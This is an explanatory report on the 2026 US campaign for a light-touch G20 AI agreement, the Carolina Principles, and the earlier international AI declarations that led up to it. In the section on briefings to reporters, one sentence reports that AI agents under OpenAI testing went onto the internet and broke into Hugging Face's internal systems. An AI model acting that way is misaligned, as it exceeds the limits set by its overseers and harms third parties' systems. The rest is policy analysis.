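# The 2026 US push for a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation

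## The G20 and the ways of regulating AI

In late August and early September 2026 the United States asked the other members of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, to accept a non-binding agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that Washington wanted governments to avoid creating new AI rules or oversight bodies. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of policy aims, and a longer Ministerial Statement in six parts. The Principles favour relying on existing law but contain no clause against new regulators.

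The American position is usually called light-touch regulation. A government that follows it relies on existing law and adds a rule only where someone can show a gap.

### How the G20 decides

Five of the 19 countries are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina) and five are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Russia). The other nine are China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Australia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and South Africa. According to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the 19 countries and the two unions account for 85 percent of world economic output and about two-thirds of the world's population. The members include the two countries that lead in building AI models, the United States and China, and many that mostly buy or borrow the technology.

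The G20 is influential but informal, with no headquarters or staff of its own. South Africa's G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), a stocktaking based largely on a survey of the members, defines this informality as the absence of a charter, a treaty or a permanent secretariat. The presidency, which rotates yearly among members from five regional groupings, holds the work together from month to month. The country in the chair sets the agenda and hosts the meetings, with some help from the previous and next holders (the three together are the "troika"). The United States has the presidency for 2026, and the United Kingdom follows. Washington centred its presidency on limiting regulatory burdens and promoting new technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*.

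The host also controls the invitations. President Donald Trump disinvited South Africa, a founding member, from the 2026 American G20 year, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) recounts. The guest list for the December summit leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which is not a member in its own right, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The G20 has no charter, so an excluded member has no formal rules to appeal to.

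Most of the G20's work happens well below the level of presidents. It runs along two tracks, one for finance ministries and central banks and one for "sherpas", the senior advisers who negotiate for each leader. Under these tracks, officials from the relevant ministries argue over drafts in working groups, which numbered more than 20 by the time of the South African review. SAIIA's *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs, puts the year's total at over 100 meetings and advises readers to think of the G20 as a process rather than a set of events.

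The Carolina Principles illustrate this process. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told ministers in Chapel Hill that the G20's Innovation Working Group had finished the Principles within a few months, according to *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. At the Innovation Ministerial, hosted by OSTP and the Commerce Department, ministers then adopted the Principles and the Ministerial Statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The remaining stage is formal adoption by the G20 leaders, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami.

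At every stage, the members decide by consensus and on an equal footing. A text passes when no member objects, so in principle Argentina can hold up a sentence as easily as China can. Consensus therefore tends to produce wording that every government can accept, with many phrases such as "where appropriate". A government's assent may mean strong support or only that it saw nothing worth opposing. Consensus also depends on which members attend. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the Principles, but the document identifies its signatories more narrowly, as the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

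The Principles are non-binding, so a government that departs from them faces no penalty. A member could adopt them in September and pass a sweeping AI law in October without breaking any legal obligation, and no court could hear a complaint about it. Gökkoyun reports that Kratsios also told the ministers that adopting the Principles does not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators.

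Non-binding texts can still have effects, though their size is hard to predict. SAIIA estimates that states usually carry out most, but not all, of what they agree at the G20. The G20's better results include the Financial Stability Board, which the members created in 2009 to monitor the world's financial system, and a 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax, which countries then had to write into their own laws. The record on trade is weaker. In 2008 the leaders promised not to adopt new protectionist measures, and about half the members in the South African survey still rank that promise among the G20's most effective. Yet in April 2025 Trump announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on almost all imports into the United States, and the G20 had no means of punishing the move. In the same survey, three-quarters of the members said the group had become less effective over time.

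A G20 text can also influence national policy indirectly. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* points out that governments cite agreed language when they act at home. A minister who opposes a new AI agency can quote the Principles in a cabinet meeting, whatever their legal status.

### Four choices in AI regulation

The dispute over the American request is about a few choices in how to design AI rules, which are easier to understand through an example. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a radiologist reviews the marks and decides what to do next. The software sometimes misses a tumour or marks healthy tissue, leading to an unnecessary biopsy in the second case.

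A government has to decide whether to regulate software that reads medical scans as AI or as medicine. A horizontal AI law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI across many sectors. The company selling the scan reader would owe duties such as record-keeping and human oversight because its product is a risky use of AI, and a firm selling software that sorts job applications might owe much the same duties. Medical law would also apply to the scan reader. Under sector-specific regulation, there is no general AI statute. The health authority writes the rules for the scan reader, the financial authority writes the rules for software that scores loans, and the two sets may have little in common. In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) compares health care with farming, where AI raises different problems. Under either approach, someone has to decide what each law covers. With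 sector rules, for example, they have to decide whether a general chatbot that will comment on an uploaded scan is a medical product.

Who enforces the rules is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. A parliament can pass a horizontal law and leave its enforcement to existing authorities. The agency that checks pacemakers and scanners would then hire AI engineers and check the scan reader too. Or the government can create an AI regulator, with its own experts and powers to inspect or fine, which would oversee the scan reader along with hiring tools and chatbots. Such a body need not be a government department. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private watchdog that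 polices Wall Street brokers under federal oversight.

Governments must also decide whether to require approval before release or rely on liability after harm. With approval before release, the company may not sell its software until an authority has reviewed the evidence and cleared it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. With liability after harm, the company can sell straight away, and the law applies when something goes wrong. The threat of paying damages is supposed to make the company careful in advance. A patient whose tumour the software missed could sue, but would generally have to show that the product was defective or that someone was careless, and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. The patient may also find it hard to establish whether the fault lay with the software,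 the hospital that installed it or the radiologist who trusted it.

Many rules fall in between. An authority can let a product onto the market and keep the power to recall it, or require the company to disclose known weaknesses and submit to audits. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a session in Chapel Hill that disclosure and audits were worth considering. Sacks also listed existing laws that apply to AI after the fact, including those on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products.

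Testing can also be voluntary or mandatory. Suppose the scan reader misses 5 tumours in 100 on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, and 20 in 100 on images from an older scanner elsewhere. If testing is voluntary, the company decides whether to try the older scanner and whether to tell buyers the result. It may well do both, since hospitals ask questions and competitors publish figures. If testing is mandatory, a law or a regulator sets at least some of the conditions, such as which images are used, what error rate is allowed, who runs the test and who sees the results. A government can require testing and reporting without requiring approval before sale. It can also leave testing voluntary but give a legal advantage to companies that follow a recognised industry standard.

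Governments can combine these options in almost any way, and the scan reader shows why "light" and "heavy" are only rough labels. In the United States, a company normally needs FDA clearance before it sells such software. That is sector-specific regulation by an existing agency, which fits the American position, but it is also approval before release, which Sacks opposed in Chapel Hill as a general system for AI. His objection is consistent with FDA clearance because it was to a new authority that would clear AI products as such, not to a medical regulator that clears medical products.

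### Sandboxes, frontier models and open-weight models

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product with some rules relaxed. The firm applies to the authority, and the two agree which rules to relax, for how long and on what conditions. For the scan reader, the terms might be a six-month trial in three hospitals, with a radiologist also reading every scan independently. In return, the company might be free to update its software during the trial without a fresh review of each version. It would report every missed tumour to the authority, which could stop the trial at any point. After six months, the company would return to the ordinary rules, unless the authority had learned enough to change them. The Carolina Principles endorse sandboxes both as a way to try out technology and as a source of evidence for better regulation.

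Sandboxes and sector rules suit products with a definite use, but much of the current argument is about frontier models, which have many uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the same model may write computer code, draft a contract and describe a chest scan. A model at the frontier this year will probably not be there next year, so a law that uses the idea needs a measurable threshold, often the amount of computing power used to train the model.

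The company with the scan reader might have built it by adding a medical layer to a large developer's frontier model instead of training its own. The health authority would then examine the finished tool, but it might have no power over the developer. No sector regulator would be an obvious choice to examine the underlying model for dangers unrelated to medicine, such as the ability to break into computer networks. Proposals to test or approve frontier models apply to that underlying model, before anyone has settled on a particular use for it.

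An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and use. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps them private offers its model as a service over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, correct a fault for every user at once or shut the service down. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that patients' scans never leave the building, and its engineers can retrain the model on local images. The developer of an open-weight model does not have to publish the training data or the code. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and Geo News describes them as gaining ground on the private systems of American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

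For a regulator, the main difference is that publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. If the scan reader runs on a private model that proves faulty, an authority can order the developer to withdraw it. Once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, the developer cannot disable them, and the authority has to deal with each hospital or company that uses one.

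## International AI agreements before the request, 2019 to summer 2026

### The principles of 2019

Governments had been signing general statements about AI for seven years before the American request. On 22 May 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries signed it, including the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*.

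The US government liked the OECD as a venue, as well as the text of its AI principles. Writing for a Commerce Department agency, Alexander (2019) explained in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that OECD members share democratic values and that the organisation gave the United States a place to promote "a pro-innovation agenda".

Under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers adopted a version of the OECD's AI principles in June 2019, and the leaders welcomed it at their Osaka summit later that month. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes this as the G20's first agreement on AI principles. China, India and Russia accepted the OECD's language even though they were not members of the organization.

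The G20 (2019) adopted a text with two sections. It "supports" the first but only "takes note of" the second, which is how diplomats acknowledge something without endorsing it. The first section contains five principles, mostly for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems. Under these principles, developers and operators should work towards widely shared benefits, respect human rights and the rule of law, be open about what their systems do, keep those systems safe, and answer for how they function. For example, a hospital using the software that reads chest scans would tell patients so. A patient harmed by a missed tumour could ask for a plain explanation of the result and challenge it. The developer would keep records of its data and decisions so that someone could trace the error.

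The second section addresses governments, and parts of it are close to what the United States wanted in 2026. It suggests that they consider testing AI systems in "a controlled environment", the idea behind a regulatory sandbox. It also calls for them to review and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition. The text neither proposes nor discourages a new AI regulator or a requirement for approval before release.

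The first principle is harder to reconcile with later American policy. It expresses the hope that AI will help reduce "economic, social, gender and other inequalities" and protect the natural environment. The first Trump administration accepted this wording, but in 2025 the second Trump administration refused to sign a statement in Paris, reportedly in part because it contained similar language.

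### How an OECD definition entered EU law

The OECD text also influenced the European Union's AI Act, which few of its signatories can have planned. It contained a definition of an "AI system", which the OECD revised on 8 November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that the new wording would probably go into the Act, and most of it did. Aspen Digital, an American policy programme, keeps the original wording in a collection of definitions, so readers can follow the changes from one text to the next.

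| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | no mention of inference | "infers" from its input how to produce outputs | the same |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same as in 2023 |
| Change after deployment | no mention | systems vary in adaptiveness | a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

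Adding "content" made the definition better suited to chatbots and image generators, which had become popular since 2019. The change to "explicit or implicit" objectives allowed for systems that learn aims from their training data without anyone writing them down.

This definition has legal force in the EU AI Act. Only companies whose products meet it can face duties and fines under the Act's rules for AI systems. The EU borrowed the wording deliberately. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" for legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance.

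The EU's use of the OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the clearest case of a non-binding AI text shaping binding law. It supports only a modest claim, because the EU had already decided to regulate AI and took from the OECD a definition of what to regulate. Many EU governments are also OECD members, so they had a say in the wording they later adopted. The definition came from the OECD text alone, because the G20 version omits it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces many regulatory definitions to a few sources, including the OECD, and finds that this borrowing made the definitions somewhat more consistent but also spread the sources' ambiguities. Definitions of an AI *model*, as opposed to a system, remain scarce and often depend on the definition of a system, which makes it harder for governments to write rules for frontier models.

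### The refusal in Paris

For several years after 2019, the United States kept joining international efforts on AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2020, the United States helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a body for research and policy cooperation. Under President Joe Biden, it signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

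The United States broke with the earlier approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that a new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). He also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, he singled out two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the General Data Protection Regulation on privacy.

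The summit's short closing statement listed priorities that included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and "sustainable for people and the planet". It called for more coordination in international governance, and participants reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel at the UN. It did not ask any country to pass an AI law or set up a regulator.

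The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 names. It includes the European Union, the African Union Commission and 13 of the G20's 19 countries, among them China, India, Japan and Brazil. It does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Argentina, Russia, Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

The British government declined to sign because, a spokesman said, the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The Americans did not immediately explain their refusal, according to Reuters. CSIS cites reports that they objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If those reports are right, the refusal had little to do with the burden of regulation, since the statement imposed none. Vance's speech attacked European laws, whereas the statement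 the Americans refused to sign barely mentioned law.

Other critics thought the statement was too weak, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The EU was also more willing to loosen regulation than Vance's speech suggested. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in Paris to cut red tape, and the EU has since deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

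### Asia, the UN and Montréal

After Paris, American officials added an offer to their criticism. Kratsios made it on 5 August 2025 in Incheon, South Korea, to ministers from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he said their governments could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". The deal was a package of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with federal loans and guarantees where needed. He said progress came from sovereignty and independence, "not global governance and technocratic control".

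That same month the UN General Assembly approved the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel by consensus, and the United States did not force a vote. But at a Security Council debate on 24 September, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS, no other country joined him in pushing back. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. In a statement on military AI for the UN's disarmament office, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

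CSIS identifies two motives for the administration's rejection of global AI governance. The administration believed that international bodies favoured burdensome rules and were open to Chinese influence, and it expected to set standards in practice by spreading American technology. Its rejection was only partial, since the July 2025 executive order on AI exports promotes worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models as well as American products. China also seeks to shape global standards, but it does so by presenting the UN as the main forum for AI rules. There it can count on support from many developing countries, and a consensus would dilute American influence.

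The United States did accept a common text on AI at APEC that autumn. APEC leaders meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, endorsed an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, although the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit. The initiative (APEC, 2025) encourages "voluntary" reviews of how ready each economy is for AI, policy exchanges and investment in data centres. It acknowledges the members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies" and does not use the words "regulation" or "governance". APEC works by consensus, so both the United States and China consented to the text.

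Around the same time, Kratsios signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea, following one with the United Kingdom in September. One purpose was to "align regulatory and standards approaches", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The administration was therefore willing to coordinate AI rules with other governments, at least through bilateral agreements with allies.

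Kratsios made his most important concession in Montréal on 9 December 2025, at a meeting of technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Fox News reports him as saying that "the benefits of AI will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation". He said some rules were necessary to earn the public's trust, and that people would not use the technology widely without that trust. He told Fox News that the White House wanted "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities".

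The declaration that the G7 (2025) ministers adopted that day supports trust in AI "through sector-specific and risk-based approaches". "Sector-specific" matches the American position, while "risk-based" is closer to European thinking, since the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. A health regulator that examines software that reads medical scans more strictly than an appointment-booking tool is arguably following both approaches. The phrase gave each side something it could defend at home, and it showed that the Americans could get "sector-specific" into a joint text without much resistance.

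### Johannesburg and the G20's own record

The G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025, between the APEC summit and the Montréal meeting. The United States boycotted the summit. Trump accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. AI was not the reason for the boycott. Months earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had objected to South Africa's themes for the year of solidarity, equality and sustainability. His objection resembled the American complaint about Paris. The summit adopted a leaders' declaration over American objections.

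Two days before the summit, Turobov published a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge on how 71 official G20 documents framed AI, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The documents never used the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI governance. Every presidency wrote about cooperation instead, including during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which divided the members. In 2023, under India's presidency, the G20 pledged to work together on "international governance for AI". Kratsios rejected a similar phrase at the UN two years later.

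The study also found that the G20 had tended to discuss AI field by field. Germany's presidency dealt with finance, Argentina's with education, Italy's with workers' rights and Brazil's with biased hiring software. This makes the American preference for sector-specific regulation look less like a departure from past G20 practice, though discussing AI by field is much easier than deciding which authority should regulate it in each one. The documents contain little about who owns AI systems, who profits from them and how much market power a few companies hold.

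Turobov concludes that the G20 deliberately insulated AI from great-power rivalry, and that this record could limit what members do later. A study of wording cannot establish the first claim. The G20 works by consensus, and neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a sentence that described it as a rival, so the group's statements would probably sound cooperative even if members were competing fiercely elsewhere. In October 2022, in the middle of the period studied, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The study is better evidence of what language the G20 will agree to. That language was consistently cooperative, which suggests that an American draft would have to leave out the talk of winning a race that was common in American speeches.

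### New Delhi

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

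He said that a lack of public trust and uncertainty about the rules were holding back the use of AI in the United States. To reduce the uncertainty, he favoured updating existing frameworks and regulating by sector and by use, so that companies could expect future rules to develop from current ones. A firm that sells software for hospitals, for example, already knows its medical regulator, and on this view it can plan better if that regulator adapts its rules than if a new AI authority starts afresh. The argument is reasonable for products with an established use, but weaker for frontier models, which have no obvious sector regulator.

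Kratsios also told governments that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. A post on the Chinese portal Sina by 天天值得买 (2026), *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署*, reports that more than 80 countries signed at first and that the total later reached 91 parties, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia. Three of those five had not signed in Paris.

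The US may have changed its position partly because India was the host. Kratsios came to New Delhi to sell technology as well as to argue about rules, and he reminded the audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export policy that placed India in a second tier of buyers. He also announced new financing for developing countries that import American AI and a branch of the Peace Corps to help install it. A public refusal would have clashed with that offer. By early 2026, the administration was rejecting global governance in speeches while accepting some non-binding declarations, including one that China also endorsed.

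### The summits of summer 2026

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), describes several AI meetings that governments held in the six weeks from mid-June. The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and the French hosts brought the heads of AI companies to lunch with them. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that called for age-appropriate AI systems and a common framework among advanced economies in place of isolated national rules. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which developers voluntarily report how they handle risks, even though officials had updated it in May.

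The United States held its own meeting on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. There, it and 34 other countries signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary, supports a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica itself, including the EU, Germany and Argentina. The joint statement was the closest precedent for the G20 request, because the United States had gathered a large group of governments in support of its general approach. But the meeting was about access to American technology, and Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. This gave them a reason to sign regardless of their views on regulation.

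The UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, with all 193 member states invited. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The new scientific panel presented its first report, warning that clear evidence of harm might come too late to act on. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies.

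In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This split had little to do with the American position. But a government that worries mainly about getting access to AI may find an American offer of technology and few rules attractive, or at least not worth resisting. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, and anything after that needs a new decision.

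Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier, and its headquarters is planned for Shanghai. China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI. No Western country joined and few African ones did, according to participants in a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Some participants thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments. Several also had doubts about Pax Silica because it lacked a public plan, and feared that the two projects together would push countries into an American or a Chinese camp.

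### The United States in the chair

In most of these meetings, another government led work on the text and the United States responded to it. France ran the Paris summit and India the one in New Delhi, while Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the UN resolution. The Americans could ask for changes, sign or stay away. They controlled the agenda at Pax Silica, but the participants were countries that had chosen to come, and China was not among them.

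The G20 presidency let US officials set the agenda in a forum that included China, the EU and most of the other governments whose rules they had criticised. They added some items and cut others, but kept AI. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) reported in early July, citing unnamed sources, that Washington was stripping down the year's programme and treating the December summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The summit was due only weeks after Xi was to host APEC in Shenzhen.

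Holding the chair also meant that other countries, rather than the United States, would have to object. The presiding country can propose the first draft, and under consensus a sentence stays in unless another member is prepared to fight it. In Paris, the United States had stood apart from some 60 signatories. In 2026, as The Next Web pointed out, a government that wanted stronger language on oversight would have to use its own diplomatic influence to seek it, and might have to do so alone. The Next Web also argued that an agreed G20 sentence is harder to undo than a speech at a summit.

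Kratsios had spent a year disparaging international efforts on AI, and CSIS had interpreted his Security Council speech as sceptical even of voluntary compacts. Yet his government was now preparing one. The two positions are compatible if governments use the compact to agree to refrain from making rules, since they would not need an international body to carry it out.

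## From the August request to adoption in Chapel Hill

### Negotiating the Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and hosted the first meeting of sherpas later that month. It narrowed the agenda to three themes: "removing regulatory burdens", energy supply chains and new technologies. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, it dropped climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability. An agreement on light-touch AI regulation suited the first and third themes.

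Officials from the member governments negotiated the Carolina Principles in the Innovation Working Group. The Star reported that the United States proposed the guidelines. Little is public about which governments asked for which changes during the months of talks. The group had finished by the time Kratsios opened the meeting on 1 September, so the ministers were there to approve a text their officials had already agreed on. The Americans who briefed reporters in the days before the meeting presumably knew most of what it contained.

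### What officials told reporters

The first detailed report of the American request seems to date from 27 August, five days before the meeting. *OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to speak at tech-focused G20 meeting*, a Reuters report (Singh and Rozen, 2026), cited an unnamed White House official who said the United States would try to persuade G20 members to sign a non-binding agreement on a light-touch approach to AI. The agreement would ask them to avoid creating new regulatory bodies and to work with private companies on testing emerging technologies.

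Much of the report was about the guests. The chief executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, were due to appear in Raleigh, North Carolina, but the meeting took place in nearby Chapel Hill.

The timing was awkward for an argument against new regulators, because OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that AI agents had gone onto the internet during testing and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI software. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Microsoft founder Bill Gates was among those urging the industry and officials to find ways to govern AI.

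The administration also had a commercial reason to act. Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this made it more urgent for the administration to keep other countries using American technology.

Reuters published another report on 1 September and updated it during the day. In the earliest version, Rozen again cited a White House official, who said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI. That version did not mention the Carolina Principles. A later version drew on the speech Kratsios was about to give, which Rozen had seen. According to the speech, countries that signed on would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" and to invest in basic research.

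The official in August described an agreement about institutions and testing, whereas the passages of the speech quoted in the September reports are about when to write new rules and contain no promise to avoid new regulators. A government that thought frontier models raised novel problems could follow the wording of the speech and still create an authority to inspect them, but it could not do so under the agreement the official described. The request to test technologies with private companies is also missing from the September reports, although the adopted text does support real-world testing.

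American negotiators may have sought a clause against new regulators and dropped it during the months of talks, or they may have pressed the point only in conversation and never put it in the draft. The dates slightly favour the second explanation, because a White House official was still describing the demand on 1 September, after the working group had finished. However, Hürriyet Daily News says that a Bloomberg report described the Principles themselves as a commitment to avoid new regulatory bodies, and that Kratsios reposted the report on social media. The repost suggests that he did not object to the description. Without the earlier drafts, it is hard to tell whether other governments removed the clause or American officials oversold the text.

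### The first day

Kratsios told the delegates on the morning of 1 September that a new technology does not always present governments with a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". In his view, they could draw general principles from the stages that most technologies go through. In Gökkoyun's account of the speech, members that adopted the Principles were agreeing to the common goals of investing in basic research, helping companies bring discoveries to market and encouraging people to adopt technology they can trust. They would keep their own legal systems and regulators. On that reading, the EU could adopt the Principles without repealing its AI Act.

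At the closing press conference the next day, he gave commercial drones as an example of a "novel" problem, saying they needed new rules because existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone deliveries. The American position therefore allowed some new regulation. The example also fits the demand for no new regulators, since the Federal Aviation Administration, which already oversaw US aircraft, took on drones as well.

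On the afternoon of 1 September, Kratsios told reporters that the Chinese government had signed the Principles. He did not give them a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Rozen and Whittington, who reported from Chapel Hill. Journalists writing about the Principles that day therefore had to rely largely on American descriptions. Rozen and Whittington wrote that signatories had agreed to avoid "entirely new regulations for AI" and to concentrate on novel situations. In the adopted wording, which is somewhat weaker, governments are asked to rely on existing law "where possible" and to use new rules to fill gaps.

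"Signed" was also imprecise, since the Principles that the G20 ministers adopted end without signatures or a list of countries. Kratsios most likely meant that China had told the Americans it would join the consensus. China's minister of science and technology, Yin Hejun, attended the meeting, and Kratsios said he and Yin had held a "great" bilateral meeting.

China agreed to the Chapel Hill text in the same week that it rejected part of another G20 statement. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that China accepted only part of the finance ministers' statement, objecting to language about global trade imbalances and debt. China was evidently willing to withhold agreement from G20 language it disliked, so its agreement in Chapel Hill was more than a formality.

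### The announcement on 2 September

Lutnick and Kratsios announced the result together at the end of the second day. "We have reached consensus on our G20 innovation ministerial statement," Lutnick said, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. He added that "all 20 countries" had agreed, after "an enormous amount of work".

Lutnick was referring to the Ministerial Statement. The first of its six parts summarises the Carolina Principles, and the rest cover subjects such as workers' skills, intellectual property and supply chains. The day before, Kratsios had described only the Principles as finished, so delegates may still have been negotiating other parts of the Statement in Chapel Hill.

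Lutnick gave few details of the bargaining. He said there was "always lots of politics" when leaders came together and that people sometimes stayed out of a consensus "to make a point", but that this time the participants had kept to the topics under discussion. He did not name any government that had considered staying out, or any issue in dispute. His remarks suggest that at least one government had reservations, but a host might say the same after any successful meeting.

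The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the adoption of both texts the same day. Kratsios called the outcome "an optimistic vision for the future of emerging technologies", and Lutnick spoke of "a historic moment of unity".

### Who was in the room

The G20 consists of 19 countries and two unions, so Lutnick's "all 20 countries" does not match its membership. The ministers issued both the G20 Ministerial Statement and the Principles only in the name of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so neither document shows whether every member attended.

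South Africa was almost certainly absent. Before the first meetings of the US G20 presidency, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not invite the South African government to any G20 engagement that year, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Bars South African Government From 2026 G20 and Invites Poland*. President Cyril Ramaphosa's office replied that South Africa remained a full member and had received no written notice of exclusion. South Africa was already absent from the first Sherpa meeting, according to the headline of The Guardian Nigeria's *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*.

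The United States was still applying the ban after Chapel Hill. In late October it left South Africa out of the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta, and China publicly supported South Africa's continued participation, according to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). Daily Maverick reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also called on the United States to invite South Africa to the December summit. These reports do not mention the Innovation Ministerial, but it took place between meetings that South Africa could not attend, and Rubio's ban had no exception for technology.

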